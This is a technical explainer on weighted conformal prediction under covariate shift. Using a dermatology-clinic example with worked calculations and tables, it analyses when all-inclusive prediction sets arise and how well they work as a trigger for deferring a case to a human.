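# All-inclusive prediction sets under covariate shift as a signal to ask a human

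## Prediction sets, shifted inputs and the decision to defer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers. The user picks a probability in advance, say 90%, and the set contains the true answer at least that often. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s, and it works with any predictive model, good or bad. The standard version assumes that the inputs a system receives in use come from the same source as the examples used to determine the size of its sets. A later extension, weighted conformal prediction, corrects the sets when the mix of inputs has changed in a known way. Sometimes the corrected set contains every possible answer. Such a set always includes the true answer but does nothing to narrow down the options. It may still be useful, because a system could treat it as a signal to stop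 and ask a person.

### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts photographs of skin marks into moles, warts and melanomas. Its engineers train a model on one batch of labelled photographs and keep a second batch, the calibration data, out of training. They then run the trained model on each calibration photograph and compute a score that measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) begins with a simple score, which is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true answer. If the photograph shows a wart and the model gave "wart" a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30.

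Say there are nine calibration photographs (a real system would use hundreds), with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The clinic wants sets that contain the true answer 80% of the time. This target is usually written 1 − α, so α is 0.2. The engineers add one to the number of photographs, multiply by the target and round up if necessary, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score, 0.60, becomes the threshold, which statisticians call a quantile. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every answer that scores 0.60 or less, or equivalently has a probability of at least 0.40.

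| New photograph | Mole | Wart | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | mole |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | mole, wart |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | empty |

For photograph C, the model is almost evenly split among the three answers, and none of them meets the threshold, so the prediction set is empty. Other scores avoid empty sets, but this example shows that high uncertainty does not automatically produce a set with all three answers.

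This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions when all ten are sorted (leaving ties aside). It therefore falls among the eight smallest with probability 8/10. The quality of the model doesn't affect this probability, but a poor model has high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets large.

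If the clinic had asked for 95%, the same calculation would have required the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so by convention the engineers would have set the threshold to infinity and included every answer in the set. Even the plain method therefore returns every answer when there are too few calibration examples for the accuracy the user demands.

### What the guarantee averages over

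Formally, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is called marginal coverage because it is averaged over the random draw of both the calibration examples and the new inputs.

Once the engineers have fixed their nine calibration photographs, the software's true coverage is also fixed, and it may not be 80%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the exact distribution of this coverage across possible calibration sets, for scores without ties. With nine examples and an 80% target, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, so an unlucky clinic could easily end up with coverage below 70%. More examples reduce this variation. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

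Coverage is still an average over inputs, even with more data. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90%, as promised, but it doesn't help patients in group B.

If the groups are few and known in advance, a simple fix is to compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration examples. A group with no examples gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction set includes every answer. With a 90% target, the same happens to any group with fewer than nine examples. An all-inclusive set then indicates that the group has too little calibration data. Those who use such sets as a signal to ask a human hope that something similar holds when inputs do not fall into neat groups.

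When inputs vary continuously, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee at every input without further assumptions. The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give starts with any input x and any answer y, however implausible, and a distribution that matches the real one except that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under this altered distribution y is the true answer at x, so a method with coverage at every input must include y there with probability at least 1 − α. But n examples from the altered distribution differ from n real ones with probability at most nε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The method therefore sees almost the same data either way, and must also include y at x with probability at least 1 − α when the data are real. The same holds for every other answer and input, so the method does no better than one that ignores the data and returns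 every answer with probability 1 − α and no answer otherwise. Without further assumptions, then, a 90% prediction set does not guarantee a 90% chance of covering the true answer for a particular input.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Averages over inputs are unreliable because the inputs can change. Inputs in the calibration data have distribution P, also called the source, and inputs in deployment have distribution Q, also called the target. Covariate shift means that Q differs from P while the relation between an input and its answer stays the same. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, give chemistry as a natural example. A laboratory may start studying new kinds of molecules, but physical law still relates a molecule to its properties in the same way.

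Back at the clinic, suppose that 90% of the calibration photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred. The engineers set one threshold for 90% coverage overall, which gives 95% coverage on the sharp photographs and 45% on the blurred ones (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90). Then the clinic lets patients send in pictures from their phones, and half of the new photographs are blurred. With the same threshold, coverage falls to 70% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70). It falls only because blurred photographs are now more common than they were in the calibration data.

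The density ratio w(x) measures the change as how many times more likely an input x is under Q than under P. Sharp photographs have a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and blurred ones 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each blurred calibration photograph should count nine times as much as a sharp one. Weighted conformal prediction does this reweighting. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, and according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), it has become the standard tool for the problem.

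Tibshirani and colleagues also measured the loss of coverage on real data, 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary sets reached 90.2% on unshifted test data but only 82.2% on a test set whose mix of inputs they had deliberately skewed. Weighting by the true ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%.

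All of this depends on the second half of the definition of covariate shift, that the relation between input and answer stays the same. If people who send pictures from home have melanoma more often than clinic visitors with identical-looking marks, that relation has changed as well, and reweighting the inputs does not correct for the change.

### Rare, impossible, or alien to both

"Unfamiliar input" is a loose phrase, and at least three different situations hide under it.

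An input may be rare under P but common under Q. Suppose photographs taken in yellow lamplight make up one in 1,000 of the clinic's calibration source and one in five of the new arrivals. Their density ratio is 200, which is large but well defined, and the theory of weighted conformal prediction applies. In practice, however, a calibration sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no such photograph.

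An input may be impossible under P but possible under Q, as when the old clinic saw only adults and the new service takes infants. Computing the density ratio then means dividing by zero, and the coverage theorem no longer applies, since it requires that Q put no probability where P has none. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in classifier training in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. They call the region where a distribution has nonzero probability its support. Weighting by the density ratio recovers the true expected loss when the training support covers the test support. When the test data fall partly outside the training support, the weighted average omits the loss there and is always too low.

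It is often impossible to tell from the data which of these two situations holds. A finite sample with no lamplit photographs could come from a source that rarely produces them or from one that never does, and Fang and colleagues note that existing statistical tests are poor at telling a change of support from an ordinary change of distribution. It therefore makes sense to use the term "support mismatch" for both cases, meaning that Q puts probability where P has none, or so little that the calibration sample has almost no points there.

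For an input unlike anything in either distribution, such as a picture of the carpet or the output of a broken sensor, the density ratio is zero divided by zero, and any estimate of it is an artifact of the estimator. Inputs that are possible but very rare are also a problem. An input with a one-in-a-million chance under both P and Q has a ratio of exactly 1, the same value that every input has when nothing has shifted. The ratio compares an input's likelihood under the two distributions and does not measure how unusual the input is, so there is no reason to expect a signal built on it to detect such inputs.

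### Handing the case to a person

Deferring means passing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work from 1970 and distinguishes two reasons to defer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the answer, often because the classes overlap, and novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training data.

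Whether to defer depends partly on what it costs. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs the clinic $500, a dermatologist's look costs $50, and the dermatologist is always right. Then the software should defer whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. In practice, dermatologists are sometimes wrong. If asking were free and all mistakes equally bad, the best rule, as derived in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), would be to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the model's top answer. When there is a fee, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) requires the expected reduction in loss to exceed it. This condition still treats the expert's performance as fixed. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out that people tire as their workload grows, which earlier methods ignored. A needless request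 then wastes the fee and uses up some of the attention that a later, harder case will need.

These rules all require an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong on a given input, and that estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A system can instead measure how novel an input is and defer above a cut-off, but someone has to choose the cut-off. The selective method of Laghuvarapu and colleagues predicts only where P and Q overlap, but a user must still set the minimum share of inputs that the system must answer.

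Prediction sets offer a possible way round this, and some robots already ask for help when their set holds more than one option. But the meaning of a full set depends on how it arose. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary conformal prediction with two possible answers, and interprets a set with both answers as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty. Under weighting, a full set can also appear because the input is so much more typical of Q than of P that the calibration data cannot support any finite threshold, whatever probabilities the model assigns. In that case, the full set indicates novelty rather than ambiguity.

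An all-inclusive prediction set could signal when to defer without a hand-tuned threshold, because the only parameter is α, which the user has already chosen. But the user chose α to set how often the sets may miss the true label, without considering the dermatologist's fee, so it may be a poor basis for deciding when to defer.

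## When the weighted set contains every answer

The alarm arises because weighted conformal prediction, when setting its threshold, must reserve part of the total weight for the new input's unknown score. If the input is unusual enough, that part is so large that no finite threshold can reach the target coverage.

### The weighted threshold

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every calibration score an equal say in the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues give each score a say in proportion to the density ratio of its input. For calibration inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a new input x, the total weight is

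W(x) = w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x).

The i-th calibration score receives weight w(xᵢ)/W(x), and the new input receives weight w(x)/W(x), called the test weight. The new input's score depends on the true answer, which is unknown, so the method uses the worst case and places the test weight on a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest value t for which the scores at or below t hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The prediction set contains every answer with a score of t or less.

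When nothing has shifted, every ratio is 1 and every share is 1/(n + 1). The added 1 counts the new photograph, which is why the clinic's engineers added one to the number of photographs before multiplying by the target.

Now suppose that eight of the clinic's nine calibration photographs are sharp, with a density ratio of 5/9, and that the one with the worst score, 0.85, is blurred, with a ratio of 5. The target is still 80%. For a new sharp photograph, the total weight is 10. Each sharp photograph, including the new one, has 5.6% of the weight, and the blurred one has 50%. The eight calibration photographs with scores up to 0.60 have only 44% in total, and adding the ninth brings the sum to 94%, so the threshold is 0.85. It was 0.60 without weights, and it rose because half of the new photographs are blurred and the only blurred calibration photograph had the worst score.

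For a new blurred photograph, the total weight is 14.4. The nine calibration scores account for 65% of it and the photograph for the other 35%. A finite threshold can cover at most 65%, less than the required 80%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains all three answers: mole, wart and melanoma.

Multiplying all the ratios by the same constant doesn't change these shares, so engineers need to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor. This is convenient because many estimators don't determine that constant.

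### Why the weights restore coverage

If nothing has shifted and we don't know which of the ten examples is the new one and which nine are for calibration, each is equally likely to be the new one. This property is called exchangeability, and ordinary conformal prediction depends on it. Exchangeability fails under covariate shift, but we can calculate how the probabilities change.

The smallest case has one calibration photograph and one new one. If the bag holds a sharp photograph and a blurred one, there are two ways it could have arisen. The probability that the calibration photograph was sharp and the new one blurred is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So the blurred photograph is the new one with probability 0.45/0.50, or 90%. The weights give the same figure, since 5/(5 + 5/9) is also 0.9.

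The general argument has the same form. If example i is the new one, the likelihood of the inputs is the density of xᵢ under Q times the densities of the others under P. This equals the product of all the densities under P, multiplied by w(xᵢ). That product is the same whichever example is new, and so is the probability of each answer given its input, because covariate shift doesn't change it. Both therefore cancel, and example i is the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/W(x). Tibshirani and colleagues call this weighted exchangeability.

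Given the contents of the bag, the new score is a random draw from all n + 1 scores, with the weights as probabilities. By the definition of a quantile, such a draw falls at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile of the list with probability at least 1 − α. The difficulty is that the list includes the new score, which is unknown.

Replacing that score with infinity avoids this problem. Moving a score from one place above a quantile to another doesn't change the quantile. So if the new score lies above the quantile of the true list, replacing it with infinity leaves the quantile unchanged, and the method leaves out the true answer either way. The same reasoning works in reverse, when the score moves back down from infinity. The two versions therefore miss the true answer in exactly the same cases. Averaging over all possible bags then gives the theorem that the set contains the true answer with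 probability at least 1 − α for inputs drawn from Q. The theorem holds for any model, any score and any number of calibration examples, but it requires the true density ratio and a Q that puts no probability where P has none. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version in which the ratio may depend on both the input and the answer. Under covariate shift it depends only on the input, so the engineers can compute the test weight before they know the answer.

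The theorem gives a lower bound on coverage but no upper bound. Ordinary conformal prediction has coverage of at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no two scores tie. Tibshirani and colleagues see no comparable bound for the weighted version without further conditions, because a single example can carry a large share of the weight. All-inclusive sets are the extreme case, since they always contain the true answer and the average in the theorem counts them as successes.

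### The exact condition

The calibration scores hold whatever share the new input leaves them, which is one minus the test weight. A finite threshold exists only if this share is at least 1 − α. The threshold is therefore infinite exactly when the test weight exceeds α. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, state the condition for numerical predictions, where the interval then becomes the entire real line. Multiplying out w(x)/W(x) > α gives an equivalent form:

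w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)).

The density ratio averages 1 over the calibration source, so the sum on the right is typically near n. The alarm then goes off at roughly these ratios:

| Calibration examples | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 5.3 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 53 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 526 | 101 |

How unfamiliar an input must be to trigger the alarm depends on the accuracy target and the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, an input can be 100 times more typical of the new conditions than of the old and still not trigger it. With 100 examples and a 99% target, a ratio of 1.01 is enough, even though such an input is barely more typical of the new conditions. If nothing has shifted, the condition gives the earlier minimum of nine examples for a 90% target and a minimum of 99 for a 99% target. With fewer examples,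 the alarm goes off for every input.

Ying and colleagues simulate a shift in a single numeric input. In deployment the input follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The calibration inputs follow the same curve centred on μ, which they move from 0 to 6. As the two curves separate, more of the 90% intervals become infinite. At μ = 6 the density ratio is exp(2 − 2x/3), which grows as x falls. If the weights of 100 calibration inputs averaged exactly 1, the condition would make the interval infinite for every x below about −0.6, or 42% of new inputs. With the same average weight and the same shift, the figure would be 83% with 10 examples, about 9% with 1,000, and about 0.6% with 10,000. Real samples would usually give somewhat more infinite intervals, because much of the average weight comes from rare, very large weights, and most samples contain few of them.

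The method also becomes more cautious gradually, as inputs become less familiar, before it raises the alarm. If the test point has weight p, the threshold is the (1 − α)/(1 − p) quantile of the calibration scores, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. For a 90% target, this is roughly the 90% quantile when the test weight is tiny, the 94.7% quantile when it is 5%, and the 98.9% quantile when it is 9%. At exactly 10%, the threshold is the largest calibration score. Above 10%, no calibration score is high enough, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer.

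### What the condition leaves out

The condition depends only on the density ratios and α, not on the calibration scores, the labels or the model's confidence in its answer. If the clinic replaced its model with a far better or far worse one, the same photographs would still set off the alarm. The engineers can therefore work out which future inputs will trigger it as soon as they have chosen the calibration inputs, before anyone has labelled anything.

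This makes the alarm different from an ordinary large prediction set. A large set often indicates high uncertainty in the prediction, which is how Angelopoulos and colleagues read it, but the alarm can go off even when the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. A set can also contain every answer without setting off the alarm. Both happen at the clinic. Take photograph A from the earlier table, which the model classified as a mole with high probability, and photograph C, for which its probabilities were almost evenly split. Suppose each photograph could have been either sharp or blurred without changing the model's probabilities.

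| Photograph | Quality | Test weight | Threshold | Prediction set | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sharp | 5.6% | 0.85 | mole | no |
| A | blurred | 34.6% | infinite | all three | yes |
| C | sharp | 5.6% | 0.85 | all three | no |
| C | blurred | 34.6% | infinite | all three | yes |

The sharp version of C gets a full set because its three answers score 0.64, 0.66 and 0.70, all below the threshold of 0.85. The question is hard for this model, and more calibration data would not make it easier. The blurred version of A gets a full set because the sample contains only one other blurred photograph. With four, and the same eight sharp ones, there would have been no alarm. A dermatologist may be useful in both cases, but the full sets have different causes, and the clinic cannot tell which cause applies by looking at the set. When the list of possible answers is short, software that uses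 the alarm should therefore check the test weight directly. This confusion is rarer in numerical prediction, where the score is usually the distance from the model's estimate, so only an infinite threshold can admit every number.

The alarm does not depend on the model, so it also gives no estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, which cost-based deferral rules require. Even if the model is excellent on blurred photographs, the alarm would still send them to the dermatologist, because the clinic has too little evidence of its accuracy on them.

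The condition also does not depend on which calibration inputs supply the weight. In the earlier example, lamplit photographs are one in 1,000 at the source and have a density ratio of 200, while all other photographs have a ratio of about 0.8. With 500 calibration photographs and a 90% target, a new lamplit photograph triggers the alarm unless the sample includes at least eight others like it. The expected number is one half, so the alarm is practically certain. With 2,500 calibration photographs, the ordinary ones alone have enough total weight to prevent the alarm. There is about an 8% chance that such a sample contains no lamplit photographs, and the software would then return a finite set, without an alarm, for a kind of photograph missing from its calibration data. The threshold would be near the 99% quantile of the ordinary scores instead of the 90% quantile, which gives some protection.

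### Versions without a test weight

All of this assumes that the software gives the new input a share of the weight. Many versions instead divide each calibration weight by the sum of the calibration weights alone, then take the 1 − α quantile of the weighted calibration scores. Since these shares already add up to one, the threshold is finite unless every calibration weight is zero, and it is the same for every new input.

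There are good reasons to drop the test weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* calls the resulting set "the natural object in practice" because it needs one threshold for all inputs and does not require the new input's density ratio. It also shows that the original threshold is never lower than the common one, so dropping the test weight never enlarges the sets. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, define weighted conformal prediction without the test weight from the start, though they credit the method to Tibshirani and colleagues. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "weighted conformal prediction" whether a system has the alarm.

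The simplification reduces coverage somewhat. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example with no shift, ten calibration examples and a 90% target. The simplified threshold is the ninth smallest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Including the new input's share raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and coverage to 10/11, or 91%. Pournaderi proves that if the squared density ratio has a finite average under P, the difference in coverage soon becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling noise as samples grow. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, shows that for samples of any size, the loss is at most the expected value of the largest single share of the weight. This bound is small for thousands of examples with moderate weights, but too large to be useful for the clinic, where one photograph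 holds between 35% and 50% of the weight.

These results concern coverage averaged over all new inputs, though, and very unusual inputs can be too rare to affect that average, so the results don't show when to defer to a human. In the clinic's example, the common threshold is 0.85 for every photograph. The blurred version of photograph A gets the set "mole", as the sharp one does, and nothing in the output shows that the evidence behind it is a single blurred picture. Wang and Goel suggest, as future work, splitting the inputs into a region with nearly exact coverage and a remainder that is rare under P, which would bring their method closer to one that can decline to answer. For now, an engineer who prefers a common threshold can compute the test weight separately, which takes one addition and one division per input once the density ratio is available.

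Systems with a common threshold can also return full sets for another reason. Some users want a coverage guarantee for their particular calibration sample, not just on average over possible samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* provides one by raising the target coverage before computing the quantile. Suppose the density ratio never exceeds 4 and the user wants at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration samples. With fewer than about 1,100 examples, the sharper of the paper's two simple bounds raises the target to 100% or more, so every input gets every answer. These full sets show that the calibration sample is too small for the guarantee, but they give no information about individual inputs.

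Other systems keep the test weight. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) sorts each sample into one of two classes and recomputes the threshold for each new sample and each class. The condition then applies to each class separately. If the test weight for one class exceeds α, that class is in the set regardless of its score, but the other may still be excluded. In Choi's setting, sensor readings help predict a pollutant level, and the density ratio depends on that level and the weather but not on the readings. Each candidate level therefore has its own test weight, and a large weight keeps the candidate in the set however poor its score. The exact set can then be an odd collection of values, so Choi drops the candidate's weight when comparing interval lengths. Under shifts of this kind, the condition can hold for some classes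 or candidate levels and not others, so it doesn't provide a single alarm for the input.

### Sets that depend on a random draw

The weighted set usually covers the true answer somewhat more often than the target requires. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, removes the excess by randomizing. For each new input, the software draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1. For each candidate answer, it adds up the shares of the calibration examples that score worse than the candidate, then adds U times the combined share of the new input and any calibration examples that tie with the candidate. The candidate stays in the set if the total exceeds α. Setting U to 1 every time would give the ordinary weighted rule.

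Li proves that this rule has coverage of exactly 1 − α when the density ratio is known. If the score is the inverse of the answer's true probability density, the rule also has the smallest expected size among all rules valid for every weighted-exchangeable distribution with those density ratios. Part of the reduction in size comes from removing answers from sets that would otherwise contain every answer, so the alarm is raised less often. When an answer scores worse than every calibration example, no calibration share supports keeping it, so it stays only if U times the test weight p exceeds α. This never happens if p is α or less, so randomizing creates no false signals of this kind. If p is greater than α, the answer stays only with probability 1 − α/p.

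For a 90% target, an input with a test weight of 11% used to produce an infinite threshold every time, and now does so 9% of the time. The figure rises to 50% at a test weight of 20% and to 80% at a test weight of 50%, but never exceeds 90%. When the new input holds practically all the weight, the rule returns every answer with probability 0.9 and no answer at all otherwise. This is the same rule, which ignores the data, that appeared in the proof that coverage at every input is impossible without further assumptions. It is reasonable here because the calibration data offer almost no information about such an input.

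At the clinic, the blurred version of photograph A would get all three answers in 42% of draws and "mole" alone in the other 58%. Of two patients with identical pictures, one could get a referral and the other not. The randomized rule still meets its guarantee on average, but a system that calls the dermatologist only when the set is full would miss more than half of these cases. The test weight is 34.6% whatever the draw, so an alarm based directly on that weight would not miss cases because of the draw.

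Li's rule also returns every answer when the new input has a density ratio of zero. This convention doesn't affect coverage or expected size, because such inputs never occur under Q. If one did turn up, it would be an input from the old conditions that was not supposed to occur under the new ones. Its test weight would be zero, so there would be no alarm with the full set.

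## What can be proved about the alarm as a test for unfamiliar inputs

The alarm fails as a test for unfamiliar inputs if it goes off for an input from the old conditions or stays silent for a kind of input that the calibration data barely contain. There is a strong general guarantee against the first failure but almost none against the second.

### False alarms are rare, even with wrong weights

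Take n calibration inputs and one new input, all from the source P. Use any fixed function to give each of them a weight, and divide by the total. The resulting shares add up to 1, so fewer than 1/α of them can exceed α. With α = 0.1, ten shares above 10% would add up to more than the whole, so at most nine inputs can be that heavy. All n + 1 inputs come from the same source, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance that it is a heavy one is at most 9/(n + 1). For any α, the chance is below 1/(α(n + 1)). This gives the following upper limits on the false-alarm rate:

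| Calibration examples | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9% | 19% | 99% |
| 999 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.09% | 0.19% | 0.99% |

The limits hold even if the engineers' estimate of the density ratio is badly wrong, provided they fit it to separate data. If they fit it to the calibration photographs, the estimator may give those particular photographs lower weights because it was trained on them as examples of the old conditions. A new photograph from the same source could then get a larger weight than they do, and the limits would no longer apply.

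The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. With 999 calibration photographs and a 90% target, the clinic should expect at most 90 needless referrals per 10,000 photographs from the old source. But a calibration sample that happens to contain few heavily weighted inputs has a small total weight, and a clinic would see more needless referrals for as long as it used that sample.

The limits are also fairly close to the worst case. Suppose the function gives the same positive weight to every photograph of one kind, which makes up 15% of the source, and zero weight to the rest. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, about 13% of new source photographs set off the alarm, against a limit of 19%. A function that gives every photograph the same positive weight never sets off the alarm at this sample size, so a low false-alarm rate is not evidence that the weights can detect unfamiliar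 photographs.

### The same quantity as an e-value

Statisticians already use the test weight in another form, the e-variable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) defines an e-variable as a nonnegative random quantity whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. A large observed value (an e-value) is therefore evidence against that hypothesis.

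One way to build an e-variable is to take n + 1 exchangeable nonnegative scores and divide the last one by the average of them all. Balinsky and Balinsky (2024), in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction Using E-Test Statistics*, prove that this ratio has a mean of exactly 1. The n + 1 ratios, computed for each score in turn, add up to n + 1, and by symmetry they all have the same mean. Since the ratio is nonnegative and has mean 1, it reaches a level c with probability at most 1/c, by Markov's inequality.

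Balinsky and Balinsky use a model's loss as the score. If we use the density ratio instead, the e-value is n + 1 times the test weight. The alarm goes off when the e-value exceeds α(n + 1), and Markov's inequality again gives the limit 1/(α(n + 1)). *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) uses conformal e-values to select promising candidates, for example in drug discovery, and cites earlier work that used them to detect novel inputs.

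The e-value measures how strongly an alarm suggests that the input is not from the old source, and this strength varies greatly. The clinic's blurred photograph had a test weight of 34.6% among ten photographs, so its e-value is about 3.5. This sets off the alarm because the threshold is 2 when α = 0.2, but it is weak evidence. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the e-value must exceed 100, so an alarm is strong evidence.

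*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes the more common conformal test for outliers, which uses ranks. It counts the calibration examples that score at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. Applied to density ratios with 999 calibration examples, a test with a false-alarm limit of 0.9% flags an input if its ratio is among the nine largest of the 1,000. With α = 0.1, this test also flags every input that sets off the alarm, because such an input has over 10% of the total weight, and at most nine of the 1,000 can have that much. It usually flags other inputs as well.

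The rank test's extra detections may not be worth having. If all the ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the conditions have hardly changed, but the rank test still flags about 0.9% of source inputs, while the alarm flags none. The two approaches can also produce very different cut-offs. In an experiment by Balinsky and Balinsky on images of handwritten digits, with 5,000 calibration images and a 5% error target, the cut-off for the model's loss was 1.50 using e-values and 0.025 using ranks.

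### What an alarm means when the ratio is right

If the engineers know the true density ratio w(x), then for any given calibration sample, the alarm goes off when w(x) is above a fixed cut-off. This is the likelihood-ratio test of P against Q, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more inputs from Q.

Suppose also that deployment mixes inputs from the old source with inputs from a new one, as when a clinic keeps its old patients and adds people who send pictures from home. The probability that an input x came from the old source is that source's share of deployment divided by w(x). With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, an alarm typically requires w(x) to exceed 111, so the probability that the input came from the old source is below 1%.

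### How common a group must be for the alarm to go off

Suppose some group of inputs makes up a share p of the source and q of the target, and every member has the same density ratio, q/p. The ratio averages 1 over the source, so the calibration weights add up to about n. A new member then sets off the alarm when q/p > nα/(1 − α), which we can rearrange as

np < q(1 − α)/α.

The left side is the expected number of calibration examples from the group. For 90% coverage, the right side is 9q. If the group makes up the whole target distribution, the alarm goes off when the expected number is below nine, which is also the minimum that a separate threshold for the group would require. The cut-off falls to 4.5 examples if the group makes up half the target distribution, and to 0.09 if it makes up 1%.

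The cut-off falls because calibration examples from outside the group also add weight, as the ordinary photographs did in the lamplit example. A calibration sample with no members of the group has a slightly smaller total weight, about n(1 − q), which raises the cut-off to q(1 − α)/(α(1 − q)) for a group that is rare at the source. The table gives this cut-off for a 95% target and the chance that a sample of that size contains no members.

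| Group's share of the target | Expected members in the sample when the alarm falls silent | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | below 1 in 100 million |
| 20% | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 83% |

When the group's share of the target equals α, the cut-off is one expected member in the engineers' sample, whatever the value of α. For a group with a smaller share, the alarm stops going off before the expected number of members in the sample reaches one.

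### A rare subgroup that the alarm misses

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives an example of such a group, a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source. The target is 99% ordinary source inputs plus an extra 1% from the subgroup, which raises the subgroup's share to about 1.05%. The density ratio is about 21 for the subgroup and 0.99 for all other inputs. The coverage target is 95%.

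A new member sets off the alarm only while the calibration weights add up to less than 19 × 21, or about 400, so the alarm does not go off with more than roughly 400 calibration examples. At 500 examples, the expected number of members is 0.25, and there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none. If it contains none, the test weight of a new member is 4.1%, just under the 5% limit, and the threshold rises from about the 95% quantile of the ordinary scores to the 99% quantile. This gives some protection, but not if the model is much worse on this subgroup.

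As an extreme case, suppose the true answer for every member scores worse than the true answer for any ordinary input. In the 78% of samples without a member, the software misses every new member and 5.0% of the other inputs, for a total error rate of 6.0%. Another 19% of samples contain exactly one member, whose score raises the threshold for all inputs. The software then misses half of the new members but only 0.8% of the other inputs, for a total error rate of 1.3%. Averaged over all samples, the error rate is 4.9%. The 95% guarantee holds, but the software misses about 88% of the subgroup and never raises an alarm.

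This is possible because the subgroup is smaller than the error budget α. Even if the software gets every member wrong, that uses only 1.05 of the 5 percentage points that the guarantee allows. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* uses this fact to show that one can cap the density ratio at 1, which removes the subgroup's extra weight, and compensate by lowering the permitted error from 5% to 4%. That trade is sensible if the goal is average coverage, but a clinic deciding which patients need a doctor can't ignore errors in a small group.

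More data would eventually help, since about 6,000 calibration examples give a 95% chance of including at least one member of the subgroup. Between 400 and 6,000, however, the alarm does not go off and the sample may well contain no members. A stricter target narrows this range. At α = 0.01, slightly below the subgroup's share, the alarm keeps working up to about 2,100 examples, where the chance of having no members is 35%. The stricter target also raises the limit on false alarms, to nearly 5% at that sample size, and makes prediction sets larger for everyone.

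### Weight from the wrong examples

The alarm can also miss a common group if calibration examples from another group have enough weight. Suppose the new service brings in both lamplit and infrared photographs, each with a density ratio of 200, and the calibration sample happens to contain ten lamplit photographs and no infrared ones. With a 90% target, the ten lamplit photographs alone have enough weight to prevent an alarm for a new infrared photograph, although they may look nothing like it.

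*Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) raises a similar concern. Under covariate shift, a few examples with extreme weights can strongly influence the interval for an input that is far from all of them. The paper's remedy also accounts for how close each example is to the new input. In a simulation with 500 examples, this produced wider intervals, and more infinite ones, in a region with very few training examples. The paper suggests that this "might actually be desirable", since a wide or infinite interval reflects the lack of data. This supports using an infinite interval as a warning, but the paper favours a version that depends on nearby examples as well as total weight.

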